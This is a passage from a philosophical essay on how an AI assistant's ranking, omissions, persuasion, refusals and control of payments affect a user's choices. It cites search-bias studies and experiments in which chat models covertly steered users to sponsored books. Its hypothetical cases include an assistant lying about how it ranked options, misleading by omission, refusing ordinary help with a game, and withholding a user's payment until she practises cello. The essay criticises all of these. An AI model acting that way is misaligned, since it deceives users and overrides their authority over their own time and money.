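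A perfectionist has to concede that even without force, his policies can insult people, and that some people lose money and get nothing they want. Some of his policies rest on the expectation that people will choose badly, and he should admit this and explain why it is acceptable. He also has to accept that the same subsidy can be more or less respectful depending on why the state offers it, whom it singles out, and whether it stops when people say no.

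A man taxed $20 to fund concerts could reasonably ask the government why he is paying for them. The government might answer that he owes it to his fellow citizens to help provide a decent range of things to do, or that he would be better off going to concerts himself. The government tells him he is wrong about his own life only if it gives the second answer. It can mostly avoid giving that answer by spending the money on places to hear music without trying to fill every seat.

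## How ranking and omission change what people choose

An AI assistant may change what Dana does by ordering its suggestions or leaving some out. Most of the evidence on how large this effect is comes from people using search engines and online shops.

### The examination model

Researchers who study search engines often start from the examination model. As *Micro-Browsing Models for Search Snippets* (2018) explains, it rests on the idea that people click on a result only if they both look at it and find it relevant. This gives a simple formula:

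chance of choosing an item = chance of looking at it × chance of choosing it once seen.

In the basic version, the chance that a person looks at an item depends only on its place in the list, and the chance that they choose it once they see it depends only on the item itself.

Suppose an assistant's list of suggestions includes a choir and a pottery class, and 30% of the people who see each one sign up for it. The choir is near the top, where 70% of people look, and the pottery class is near the bottom, where 20% look. The choir gets 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of people and the pottery class gets 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the assistant swapped them, the pottery class would get the 21%. The 15-point difference is a position effect, because it comes from an item's place in the list and not its merits. Merit can't always make up for a low place. Even if everyone who saw the pottery class signed up, it would get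 only 20% of people, slightly less than the choir.

If the assistant leaves out the pottery class, the class's share falls to zero among people who don't already know about it. Dana can't choose the class if she has never heard of it, but she plays the game most evenings, so she is unlikely to forget the game just because an assistant doesn't mention it. Omission is therefore a poor way to keep people from a familiar temptation, though it can easily keep them from something good they haven't yet discovered.

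The model is only a rough guide. *Measurement and applications of position bias in a marketplace search engine* (2022) notes that the basic version ignores the quality of the surrounding items, although an average choir may look appealing among three dull suggestions. In other versions, the chance that a person looks at an item depends on what she has already clicked on, since people usually stop once they find what they want. *From Latent to Observable Position-Based Click Models in Carousel Interfaces* (2026) adapts the model to the swipeable rows that many websites use, giving each row and column its own chance of being looked at.

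### Looking at the top and trusting it

*Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (Joachims, Granka and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment that tracked the eyes of Cornell undergraduates as they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the top two results about equally often but clicked much more on the first. They paid far less attention to results below about the sixth, which they usually had to scroll down to see.

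Students might have chosen the first result because it was better. To test this, the researchers secretly swapped the top two results for some students and reversed the whole page for others. Judges separately assessed how promising each result looked. In the swapped group, when the judges preferred the top result, students who clicked on only one of the two chose the top one in 15 of 16 cases. When the judges preferred the second, students still chose the top one in 10 of 17 cases.

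The basic examination model cannot explain this, because it assumes that position affects only what people look at. These students also seem to have taken a high place as a sign of quality, which the researchers called "trust bias". Their trust had limits, since they read more of the page when the results were in reverse order, and the average position of the results they clicked on moved down from 2.66 to 4.03. But none of them suspected that anyone had tampered with the results.

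Only five students in the swapped group had usable recordings, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2007) add in a longer account of the research, *Evaluating the Accuracy of Implicit Feedback from Clicks and Query Reformulations*, that the students seemed savvier at searching than most people. Others might rely on the order even more.

*The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* plausibly explains where such trust comes from. Most searches are for simple facts, such as the capital of Kentucky, and the top result nearly always gives the right answer. People learn to trust the top result, and they still trust it when they ask which brand of guitar is best. Dana could easily bring the same habit to a question about her evenings.

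It is less clear that this trust lasts until the final decision. Travel websites usually put good hotels near the top, which makes it hard to tell whether people book a hotel because of its position or its quality. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) addressed this problem using about 4.5 million observations from hotel searches, some of which showed the hotels in random order. According to Hospitality Net, the study found that a high position caused people to look into a hotel but did not necessarily have a direct effect on whether they booked it. Position still influenced bookings indirectly, because people rarely book a hotel they have not looked into.

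The two studies are compatible, because Joachims and colleagues measured which results people opened, while Ursu also followed what they did next. A high position seems to make people more likely to look at an option, after which they judge more for themselves. If Dana went to a choir rehearsal because the choir was first on a list, its position might have little to do with whether she went back. But a traveller can compare hotels in a few minutes, whereas Dana might need months to find out whether a choir suits her.

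However, Ursu points out that rankings save people effort and make them more likely to find something suitable, so an assistant wouldn't help Dana by shuffling its suggestions. A ranking deserves some trust if it reflects what Dana wants, but the danger is that she may trust it just as much if it doesn't.

### Rankings that favour one side

Some experiments have tested whether a biased ranking can change people's opinions as well as their clicks. In *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* (2015), Epstein and Robertson ran five experiments in two countries and concluded that biased search results could shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more. In *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)* (2018), Epstein, Robertson and colleagues repeated the test as part of a series with 3,600 people from 39 countries and found a shift of 39.0%.

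Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, used the same approach for questions unrelated to elections, such as whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. They screened out people with strong opinions and gave the rest up to 15 minutes with a mock search engine. Everyone could reach the same 30 web pages, spread over five pages of results. A third of the participants saw the pages supporting one view first, another third saw the opposite order, and the rest saw the two sides alternate. In the three experiments, the number of people who held the view that the ranking favoured rose by 25.0%, 30.9% and 17.8%.

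These percentages measure growth in the number of people who hold the favoured view. In the experiment on artificial intelligence, that number rose from 124 to 155 among the 246 people who saw a biased ranking. This is a 25% increase, but the view gained only about 13 people in every hundred who saw the ranking. That is still a large effect for 15 minutes of reading. Noticing the bias may not protect people much. Epstein and Li report that 38.2% of the people shown biased rankings in this experiment noticed something wrong. In one of the 2015 experiments, the few who noticed shifted even further than the rest.

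Epstein took part in all of these studies, so a test by a different group is especially useful. In *This Is Not What We Ordered*, Draws, Tintarev and colleagues (2021) suspected that earlier experiments had not separated the effect of seeing one side first from the effect of seeing more of it, since a first page that mostly favours one side does both. They therefore showed people ten results, five for and five against a claim, such as that zoos should exist, and varied only the order. Most people changed their attitudes after reading, but the order had no detectable effect on how their attitudes changed. An unplanned further analysis suggested that people moved towards whichever view most of the results they read supported.

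If this is right, a biased ranking changes opinions mainly by keeping people from reading the other side, and it has little effect on those who read both. It would work much like omission. When an assistant names only four or five activities, which ones it names could then matter more than their order. The evidence is not conclusive, because an experiment that finds no effect may have missed a small one.

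A single answer at the top of the search results may also discourage people from looking further. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* describes an election experiment in which 213 people saw an answer box with their biased search results and 208 did not. The shift towards the favoured candidate was 48.7% with the box and 44.1% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. But people who saw the box opened an average of 3.35 results, compared with 4.25 for those who didn't, which is harder to explain by chance. Someone who asks a chat assistant might not see a list of other results.

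### Assistants with instructions to steer

A chat assistant can describe options as well as rank them. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, tested how much difference this makes. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used an ordinary search page, while others chatted with one of five leading models of the time, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had randomly picked a fifth of the books to be "sponsored", so people who ignored the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

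| How the system promoted sponsored books | People who chose one | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat with hidden instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat that persuades, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chat with hidden instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

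The detection score is an average across people. Each person's score is the share of the books they named as promoted that really were promoted, or zero if they noticed no bias.

Putting sponsored books first had little effect. In the neutral chat, nearly three-quarters of people chose something else. The assistant's search tool returned only five books at a time, so most people probably looked at all of them, and being listed first would then give a book little advantage. Salvi and colleagues did not test an assistant that offers a single suggestion, so we don't know how often people would take it.

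Instructions to persuade had a far larger effect, with people choosing sponsored books at nearly three times the rate for the search page. The models praised the sponsored books in ways tailored to the reader, and they warned about the other books or described them in a flat sentence or two. People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the model had criticized or neglected the alternatives, although Salvi and colleagues caution that this is only a correlation, because the models chose their tactics to suit each conversation. In the examination model, warnings and flat descriptions lower the chance that someone chooses an item once she has seen it. If the assistant gives Dana a glowing paragraph about the cello followed by one dull line about a pottery class, the effect is close to leaving the class off her list.

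Only 22.3% of people who talked to the openly persuasive models reported any bias, and 14.6% did when the models had instructions to be subtle. Those instructions also cut the share of people who chose a sponsored book by about 20 percentage points, but that share was still about twice what chance would produce.

Even with a warning at the start and a label on every sponsored book, more than half of the participants chose a sponsored book. The 5.7-point drop from the unlabelled version was not statistically significant. The study could have missed a modest benefit, because the researchers had planned their samples to detect differences of about 10 points and tested the labels two weeks after that version. They suggest that people saw which books had sponsors but didn't realise that the model's whole way of talking favoured those books. Similarly, if an assistant told Dana that it preferred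 music to games, she might know its opinion without knowing that it had left out the best reason to choose pottery.

Salvi and colleagues also offered people a dollar in place of their book. Between 30% and 39% kept the book in every group, and the differences between groups were not significant. The researchers conclude that the models had produced genuine conviction, but that seems too strong. The books cost $7.40 on average, so if about two-thirds of every group preferred a dollar, few people can have cared much which book they got. A better conclusion is that steering did not make people value their choice less, at least until they learned of it. After the researchers explained the steering, the share who kept their books fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion.

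Evidence from everyday use is weaker. *From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) matched people's conversations with assistants to their later searches and browsing, and concludes that assistants can move people towards brands they had shown no interest in before. But the study did not control what the assistants recommended, and some people who ask an assistant about running shoes were going to look up the big brands anyway. The paper also does not disclose its sample size.

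### When the assistant itself responds to order

In all these studies, a person made the final choice. Dana could instead ask an assistant to book an activity for her, or to pick out a few from the council's long list. The order of that list might then affect the assistant's choices, whether or not it would have affected hers.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested this with a mock online shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. They shuffled the products many times and asked three models to buy one for a typical person. All three favoured the top row, but GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, Claude Sonnet 4 the middle two, and Gemini 2.5 Flash the two on the right. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the same product about five times as often in the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner.

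The examination model does not explain well why position affects AI models' choices. An AI model receives the whole page at once, so a low position does not hide a product from it as it would from a person who stops scrolling. The page layout does not explain the effect either, because order still mattered when the researchers replaced the page with a plain text list. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, its bias switched from the bottom row to the top. Newer models have since replaced all three, and that switch is a good reason not to guess which positions the new ones favour.

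Labels also changed what the models chose. For a product with a 10% chance of being chosen, a "Sponsored" tag lowered that chance to between 8% and 9%, and an "Overall Pick" tag, which shops use to recommend a product, raised it to between 20% and 43%. An assistant could therefore pass on a shop's preferences to its user without being told to.

The order of options affects both which ones an assistant suggests and which of those the user chooses. Suppose the council lists its activities alphabetically, and an assistant suggests archery 60% of the time because it is near the top but yoga only 20% of the time. If Dana looks at 70% of the assistant's suggestions and would choose either activity 30% of the times she sees it, her chance of choosing archery is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6%, and her chance of choosing yoga is 4.2%. Shuffling the suggestions before she sees them would not help, because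 the assistant has usually left out yoga by then. The developer would have to shuffle the council's list before the assistant reads it.

### From a purchase to a way of spending evenings

The studies by Ursu, Salvi and Allouah and their colleagues are about shopping, so we shouldn't expect their figures to hold for decisions about how to live. Shoppers make one purchase and often have little at stake, like the readers who gave up their books for a dollar. The opinion experiments are a little closer to Dana's situation, but they excluded people with firm views, and Dana may have very firm views about the cello. She is probably easier to steer on how to spend a free evening than on a question she has thought about for years.

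In other ways she may be easier to steer than a shopper. A traveller can check a hotel's price and ratings, but a year in a choir has no ratings to check. Salvi and colleagues note that repeated conversations could make people trust an assistant more or make them more sceptical, and their single-session study could not show which.

Another difference is that repeated requests can reduce the effect of ranking but not of omission. In the example of the choir and the pottery class, suppose that the same 30% of people would like each activity whenever they noticed it, and that they ask for suggestions every evening. On the first evening, 21% discover that they like the choir and 6% that they like the pottery class. If people look at different parts of the list on different evenings, about 89% will have seen the pottery class by the tenth, since 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89. By then roughly 27% will have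 discovered that they like it, against 30% for the choir. The gap would close more slowly if the same people always read only the top line. But if the assistant never mentions the pottery class, asking for ten evenings will not help anyone find it.

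## Where an AI assistant's surfacing, ranking and omitting fall

An assistant can change how Dana spends her evenings without wronging her, since good advice changes what people do as well. Whether it acts more like a council opening a music school or like one exaggerating the game's dangers depends on the details. Suppose that when Dana set the assistant up, she wrote that she would like to get back into music, though she still plays the game most nights. On a free Tuesday she asks it for help, and it does one of these things:

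1. It adds cello lessons to a list of suggestions.
2. It puts the lessons first because they fit what she wrote.
3. It puts them first because its designer thinks music is better than games.
4. It puts them first for the designer's reason but tells her that it ranked the list by her preferences.
5. She asks what is on tonight, including anything in her game, and it leaves out a tournament that starts at eight.
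6. It tells her that it will not help with the game.
7. It has access to her bank account, and when she tells it to pay for her game subscription, it holds the payment back until she has practised the cello.

### Four questions about an exchange

The differences between enabling, manipulating and coercing people suggest four questions:

1. Can Dana still take her other options at the same cost?
2. Does the assistant influence her through reasons that she can assess?
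3. Would the influence survive disclosure, so that it still worked if she knew about it?
4. Is she worse off than in some defensible baseline situation?

Defenders of nudges often rely on whether people can still choose the other options as easily as before. Sunstein (2015), in *Nudges, Agency, Navigability, and Abstraction*, replies to critics that people keep their full agency because nudges leave them free to choose. In *Liberal AI* (2026), he argues that AI "choice engines" could make up for people's missing information and biases while preserving their autonomy. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* objects that even these engines would steer people towards choices they would not have made on their own. But a map also does this when somebody is about to take the wrong road. A more serious problem is that a lie can leave every option as easy to choose as before. If the assistant lies about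 how it ranked the list, Dana can still pick the activity at the bottom just as easily.

The question about reasons works for the lie, but it is harder to apply when nobody says anything false. In *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, Graff (2025) imagines Alice, who scrolls past photos of her friends at parties, becomes unhappy about her evenings at home, and then sees an advertisement for concert tickets. Graff thinks that autonomous people act for good reasons that also fit their own projects. Alice may have a good reason to hear the band, but if she had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, that reason doesn't come from her own plans. Graff accepts that one evening makes little difference and that the pattern is what matters. This is more reassuring about a single exchange with an assistant than about a product that Dana uses every day.

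The question about disclosure exposes lies and hidden motives well, but it misses coercion, because a threat works only if the victim knows about it. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) adds that people who have gradually handed their judgement over to a system may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement. Their acceptance is therefore poor evidence that their decisions are still their own.

### What to compare the assistant with

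Having no assistant is a very low standard of comparison. Graff uses something like it for social media, arguing that people are generally better placed to run their own lives without feeds that target their weaknesses. The comparison suits a product that may be worse than nothing. But Dana's assistant could lie about its ranking and still leave her with more ideas for the evening than she had before. Similarly, a client can complain about an accountant who steals £50 from him, even if the accountant also saves him £500 in tax.

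An alphabetical list always puts archery above yoga, while a random list of five activities puts each one first about one night in five. The random list is a useful baseline for measuring how strongly a ranking favours the cello. It is much less useful for deciding whether the ranking wrongs Dana, because every helpful ranking departs from it. If she asked for something cheap and close to home and got a shuffled list, she could fairly say that the assistant had not helped.

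A ranking by Dana's stated aims is closer to what she wants from it, and may differ sharply from a ranking by her habits, which would put the game first. *Recommended Selves* (2026) argues that current recommender systems frustrate people's second-order desires (desires about what to want) because the systems learn from behaviour that reveals little about those desires. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) holds that when a user's authorised priorities conflict with patterns an agent has learned, the agent must not silently replace the priorities with the patterns.

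When a user's aims change, a personal AI adviser may "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, or "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she aspires to now. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, calls this the Anchoring Problem. If Dana has ignored every musical suggestion for two months, she may be giving in to temptation or she may have decided to quit the cello, and the assistant's records could look the same either way. Lang's solution is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out the discrepancy and works through it with the user. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025) similarly takes philosophical discussion as its model for changing someone's view while leaving the view her own. The assistant could ask Dana whether she still wants music on her list, as long as it doesn't ask too often.

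In most of these cases, the best baseline seems to be what the developer led Dana to expect. A writer on AskPhilosophers observes that people expect a lawyer or an agent, but not an enemy, to disclose relevant information, and that hiding it betrays their trust. If the developer advertises an assistant that helps people with whatever they have in mind, Dana can expect a ranking that serves her aims. She would expect something else from an app she knowingly installed from a music charity.

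A weakness of this baseline is that a company could lower people's expectations in order to do as it likes. A sentence on page 14 of the terms of service about rankings reflecting "our values" would not change what Dana expects, so it should not count. Even a prominent warning could not make everything permissible, because some of her rights, such as the right to control her own money, do not depend on what anyone told her.

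### No particular order is unavoidable

A list needs an order, so a developer might answer complaints about ranking as some defenders of nudges do, by saying that some influence is unavoidable. But five suggestions can appear in 120 orders, and the developer could have avoided any particular one.

In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) defend a more careful version of the excuse. They deny that paternalism is inevitable, since a school cafeteria manager could arrange the food for profit or at random rather than for the pupils' good. But they think knowledge changes a manager's position. Carolyn, a manager who can predict fairly well what customers will choose under every layout open to her, cannot avoid picking one whose effects she foresees, so customers have no complaint against her merely for using layout to steer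 them. Bill has learned only one trick and could have left the counter as it was instead of trying it out, so customers do have that complaint against him.

A developer that has tested how order affects its users is more like Carolyn than Bill. Ivanković and Moles seem right that if it knows alphabetical order hides the yoga class, it is responsible for that effect even if nobody intended it. Their argument excuses Carolyn for arranging the food, but she must still answer for the arrangement she chose because, as they acknowledge, the argument is neutral about what a layout should promote. Similarly, the developer has to order the list somehow, but that gives it no reason to follow the designer's tastes over Dana's.

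*In Defense of Intentionally Shaping People's Choices* goes a little further, arguing that people who cannot avoid contributing to others' choices may consider which choices they promote, and that doing so often falls within their legitimate sphere of control. A cafeteria manager's sphere plausibly includes the counter, but it is much less clear that a software designer's includes Dana's Tuesday evening.

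Assistants also have alternatives that cafeterias lack. Software can easily remove anything dangerous from a list of five activities and shuffle the rest. This avoids the problems that make Ivanković and Moles doubt that randomising is usually sensible, which are that a random park or cafeteria is hard to picture and a truly random layout might do harm. An assistant can also ask Dana how she would like the list sorted, or tell her how it sorted it. *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* (2024) describes recommenders that let people ask why they saw something, edit the statement of preferences behind it, or override a suggestion. The paper acknowledges that a model's account of its own reasoning is not yet perfectly faithful, so a developer would need to check that the explanation matches the ranking.

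Explanations also require attention. Ivanković and Moles imagine a pupil who studies the cafeteria's warning posters for several days, then stops noticing them because he has exams. Dana will probably stop reading explanations too, so the developer still needs a defensible ranking for the evenings when she reads only the top line.

### Suggesting the cello

If the developer advertises the assistant as a general helper, the answers to the four questions are roughly these:

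| What the assistant does | Other options cost the same? | Reasons she can assess? | Survives disclosure? | Worse off than she could expect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds cello lessons | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, unless they displace something better |
| Puts them first for her stated aims | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Puts them first for the designer's reasons | Yes | Only if it gives them | Perhaps | Yes, unless it tells her |
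| Does so and claims to follow her preferences | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Leaves out the tournament | Almost | No | No | Yes |
| Openly refuses to help with the game | Almost | Yes, if it explains | Yes | Yes, slightly |
| Holds back her payment | No | No, it uses pressure | Yes, if she cannot easily pay herself | Yes |

Adding the lessons is a clear case of enabling, since Dana learns of an option that she can ignore. The best argument against this description is that if the assistant always gives five suggestions, adding the cello means dropping something else, perhaps the pottery class that she would have liked more. The assistant then enables one activity by displacing another, much as the council would if it put the music school in the hall where Dana's friends used to meet. Allowing a sixth suggestion would mostly solve this problem.

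Putting the lessons first because of what Dana wrote makes them more prominent, but only by reminding her of a reason she already has. A critic could say that the assistant is holding her to a passing wish, and that she may mistake the top place for a judgement about what she ought to do, since people tend to trust whatever comes first. Briefly explaining why the lessons come first would answer most of this criticism, because Dana could then say that she has changed her mind.

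If the lessons come first because the designer prefers music, Dana may see exactly the same list as she would if it were ranked by her aims. One reason the designer's motive could still matter to her is that only a ranking by her aims depends on what she wants. If she had said she wanted to get fit, that ranking would have put swimming first, while the designer's would still have started with the cello.

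This kind of nudge could at least be open. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, Lazar (2024) thinks that AI agents that filter what people see online could be "modestly paternalistic" in a transparent way. If the assistant told Dana that its makers put music first because they think it is good for people, its ranking would be like an open recommendation from the council. Otherwise, the ranking comes close to manipulation, because she will probably assume it reflects what suits her. *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) argues that an opaque algorithm can undermine people's autonomy even if it is reliable and fair. That seems true here, since even if the makers are right about music, Dana can't weigh their reason for putting it first unless she knows what it is.

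One objection is that people promote their own tastes all the time without announcing it. Dana has a friend who is always recommending concerts, and nobody would say that he manipulates her. But she knows him and can discount his advice, whereas she knows nothing about the designer, who may be influencing thousands of other people in the same way. *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* (Tarsney 2024) argues that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards against deception and manipulation than we ordinarily apply to people. Dana's ignorance of the designer is a good reason to agree.

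The designer is at least trying to benefit Dana, unlike a company that sells the top place to a cello teacher. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) calls on developers to build agents that serve users without competing obligations to platforms. A designer who wants to spread music has no such obligation, but that aim can conflict with Dana's.

Claiming to rank by Dana's preferences turns the nudge into deception. The lie does less harm tonight, because Dana did write that she wanted to play again, so the claim is nearly true and she would have seen the same list anyway. But she will go on relying on the claim, including on evenings when she and the designer want different things.

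### What the assistant's silence tells her

Leaving out the tournament could be a mild form of coercion, a form of deception, or just a failure to enable. Coercion fits worst, because the assistant threatens nothing and Dana can open the game and see the tournament herself. If she were blind and relied on the assistant to read everything aloud, leaving out the tournament would come closer to blocking an option. That might begin to look coercive on Anderson's view, which ties coercion to a large advantage in power. But most people who use an assistant can easily look elsewhere.

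Most omissions are only failures to enable. If an assistant lists five of a town's 40 activities for Dana, it leaves out 35, and it would be absurd to say that it deceives Dana about all of them. In *The morality of deception*, Lycan defends a "large and principled break" between deceiving people and merely not disclosing things to them, though he accepts that silence can deceive in some contexts.

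Dana's question provides such a context because she asked specifically about her game. The philosopher Paul Grice held that people in a conversation normally give as much information as it requires, so if the assistant mentions a choir and a quiz but no tournament, she will conclude that there isn't one. *Lying and Omissions* (2018) draws on Grice's rule and holds that half-truths can be as misleading and dangerous as outright lies. *Lying by Omission*, by Chernak, Dietrich and colleagues, reports that the leading theories of lying all require an assertion, so by those theories the assistant has not lied. That is a weak defence, because Dana ends up with the same belief as if it had told her there was no tournament.

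*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), an AI research paper, defines deception more broadly, to include any failure to provide relevant true information as well as making things up. Taken literally, this would make nearly every short list deceptive. The definition should also require that the person had good reason to expect the information.

Since the assistant knew that Dana wanted more music in her life, tact excuses leaving out the tournament when she asks for ideas, but not when she asks about her game. Similarly, a man whose friend is trying to drink less might reasonably not mention the pub quiz when the friend asks what they should do tonight. But if the friend asks whether there is a quiz at the pub, and the man lists everything else that is on, the man has misled his friend. If Dana only asks what is on, whether tact excuses the omission depends on whether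 she takes the list to be complete. The assistant could prevent that misunderstanding by telling her that it had left out games.

The designer may not have intended the omission. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested how five models' answers changed with what they had stored about a user, and found that the models silently left out facts critical to the user's decision, at rates from 0.07 to 0.49 across models. Deciding what an answer had to include before applying the stored profile restored much of the missing content. If a stored note about music caused the assistant to drop the tournament, nobody would be to blame for manipulation under theories that require an intention.

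Graff's theory handles this better because it treats harmful online influence as a kind of negligence. An influence is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the company could have refrained from it, unless something outweighs the wrong. A developer that knows about such omissions and about a partial remedy can hardly claim ignorance. Missing one tournament is a small loss, so the argument is much stronger when the omitted facts concern someone's health or savings.

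### Refusing openly

If the assistant tells Dana that it will not help with the game, it deceives nobody. She knows what it is withholding and can find the tournament herself. This is a fairly mild failure to enable, although if the developer promised her general help, she will be slightly worse off than she expected.

It is less clear whether the assistant should refuse. *Positive Alignment* (2026) asks when an AI system may resist people's stated preferences for the sake of their longer-term flourishing, and describes the question as underexplored. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) proposes that conversational agents put users' best interests first, as lawyers and other fiduciaries must. It considers the objection that such an agent would refuse to recommend a vape because vaping is unhealthy. It replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, but concedes that it is hard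 to decide which harms the agent should prevent. The game is presumably much less dangerous than vaping, so the case for refusing Dana is even weaker.

*Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that assistants should sometimes push back, and that they can avoid paternalism if they state their objectives, justify the pushback and let the user override it. A flat refusal fails the last condition. The assistant would meet all three if it reminded Dana that she had wanted to play the cello on Tuesdays and then gave her the tournament's starting time when she insisted.

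Open refusal is most worrying when it turns into pressure. Suppose the assistant will look up the tournament only after Dana has practised. Like the donor's ultimatum to the college, this is a threat compared with what normally happens, though a weak one while Dana can look up the tournament herself. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that websites that shut out an agent acting for a user interfere with the user's own exercise of her rights. An agent that merely declines a task does not interfere in this way, just as a solicitor who turns down a case does not prevent the client from hiring another.

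An assistant can also moralise too much when it refuses. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations, describes a pattern in which an assistant acted as a moral arbiter on matters such as gaming, spending and dating. It told people what they "must" do, sometimes over more than 200 exchanges, and they kept asking its permission and often adopted its verdicts as their own standards. One refusal won't do that to Dana, but a lecture encourages her to treat the assistant as a judge of how she spends her evenings. A refusal with no explanation gives her nothing to assess, so if the assistant refuses, it should probably give a short reason and tell her where else to look.

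### Holding back a payment

When the assistant holds back the £10 for Dana's subscription, it uses her own money to put pressure on her. If it tells her that it will pay only after she practises, it threatens her on either a normal or a moral baseline, because she usually controls her own money and has a right to. Moked would probably say that the pressure is too slight to coerce her if she can pay the bill herself in a minute, but it may well be enough if she cannot pay before the tournament starts. If the assistant delays the payment without telling her, it makes no threat, but it leaves her believing that it has paid.

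Even a delay too mild to be coercive goes beyond what Dana authorised. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent's legal authority covers what the principal tells it to do and what it reasonably understands the task to need. Paying a bill does not require anyone to play the cello, so that authority does not cover the delay. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose AI agent, the students objected to unauthorised action, not incorrect output. This is evidence that people expect an agent with access to their affairs to stay within what they authorised.

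The duty of loyalty governs how agents use the authority they have and does not give them more. It therefore does not justify the delay, although it offers the best defence, since an agent must also act for the principal's benefit and Dana wrote that she wanted to play again. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI agents that bargain on people's behalf, treats loyalty and obedience to actual authority as separate duties, and requires an agent to ask before it exceeds its authority. Similarly, a solicitor who thinks her client is buying a bad house may tell him so, but she may not delay paying the deposit.

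It would be different if Dana had told the assistant to hold the payment until she had practised for half an hour. The assistant would then be carrying out her plan, like the friend she asked to nag her. But suppose that at a quarter to eight she has not practised and tells it to pay anyway. *Delegation Rights* (2026) defines delegation as revocable, so a user can always withdraw an agent's authority, which suggests that the assistant should pay. That makes the arrangement weaker than Dana may have wanted. She could reasonably ask for a stricter one, such as a rule that she can change the instruction only a day in advance, but she would have to choose that rule explicitly, and a note about getting back into music is not enough.

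## Whether limits on the state apply to assistants used by millions

Dana's assistant belongs to a company, so its developer might say that objections to a council's plans for her evenings don't apply to it. Moked, who defended mild taxes and subsidies, offers a way to test this reply. He thinks anyone who wants to keep ideals of the good life out of politics must explain why the restriction applies to the state and not to everyone else. Many arguments for the restriction don't explain this. If the objection is that nobody can know whether music is better than a game, it applies as much to Dana's friend recommending the cello as to the council. The complaint that cheap lessons give her a bad reason to play has the same problem, as Moked's example of the composer and the jingles showed.

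An objection that applies only to states must rely on some special feature of states. Philosophers have suggested at least five: states punish people, collect compulsory taxes, are hard to leave, speak with public authority, and owe their citizens equal treatment. A developer with none of these features could favour music as freely as Dana's friend does.

### Punishment, taxes, authority and equality

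A developer cannot jail or fine Dana, but it can close her account or have the assistant refuse a task. Kapoor and colleagues expect that agents controlled by platform companies will police users' behaviour more assertively. The effect on Dana depends on how much she relies on the assistant. If she uses it only for suggestions, losing it is a nuisance. If it manages her calendar, messages and payments, a threat to suspend her account would put real pressure on her, though far less than a court can.

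Taxes separate the state from an assistant more clearly. Dana's neighbour, who hates music, has to help pay for the music school, but he pays nothing towards an assistant he doesn't use. A free assistant may make money from its users' attention instead. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) reports that OpenAI has announced advertising inside ChatGPT across Europe. A commission on bookings would be more like a tax, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that platform agents could extract extra rent from the transactions they handle. If an assistant took 10 per cent of every fee paid through it, and the choir raised its fees for everyone to cover this, members who had never used the assistant would pay too. The choir could refuse such bookings, but that would be hard if most of its new members came through the assistant.

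Moked thinks public authority is a better reason for limits than coercion. He accepts that a judgement backed by the state has a symbolic significance that a private person's lacks, and that the insult it conveys can be a conclusive objection to a policy, especially on religion. A developer probably insults people less than a state does, because it does not speak for their fellow citizens. If its assistant ranks the game last, Dana may be annoyed, but she has not learned that her town looks down on her. But a developer may influence people more than a state does, because they may defer to an assistant more than to a council. Some people have treated an assistant as a moral arbiter, and it is hard to imagine anyone treating a council leaflet that way.

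The duty of equal treatment comes from Ronald Dworkin's early argument against subsidies. He thought a state must show equal concern for its citizens by giving them fair shares of resources and then letting their own purchases determine what society produces. A subsidy for music interferes with that process. Moked replies that equal concern might mean treating each person according to all the moral considerations that apply to her, which could include what is good for her. On either view, the duty belongs to the state, and a company may make an app for cellists and ignore everybody else. But Dworkin's process seems fair only if people know what is available, so a developer whose assistant hides a pottery class also interferes with it.

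### How easily Dana could leave

The best argument for treating the developer as a private adviser is that Dana can delete the assistant, but would have to move house to escape her council. If there were many assistants promoting different ideals, she could pick one that promoted hers. Chan's moderate perfectionists should welcome this, since they want many centres to promote the good. One assistant might promote sport, another might promote religious study, and a third might treat games as a perfectly good way to relax, without anyone having to agree on which was right.

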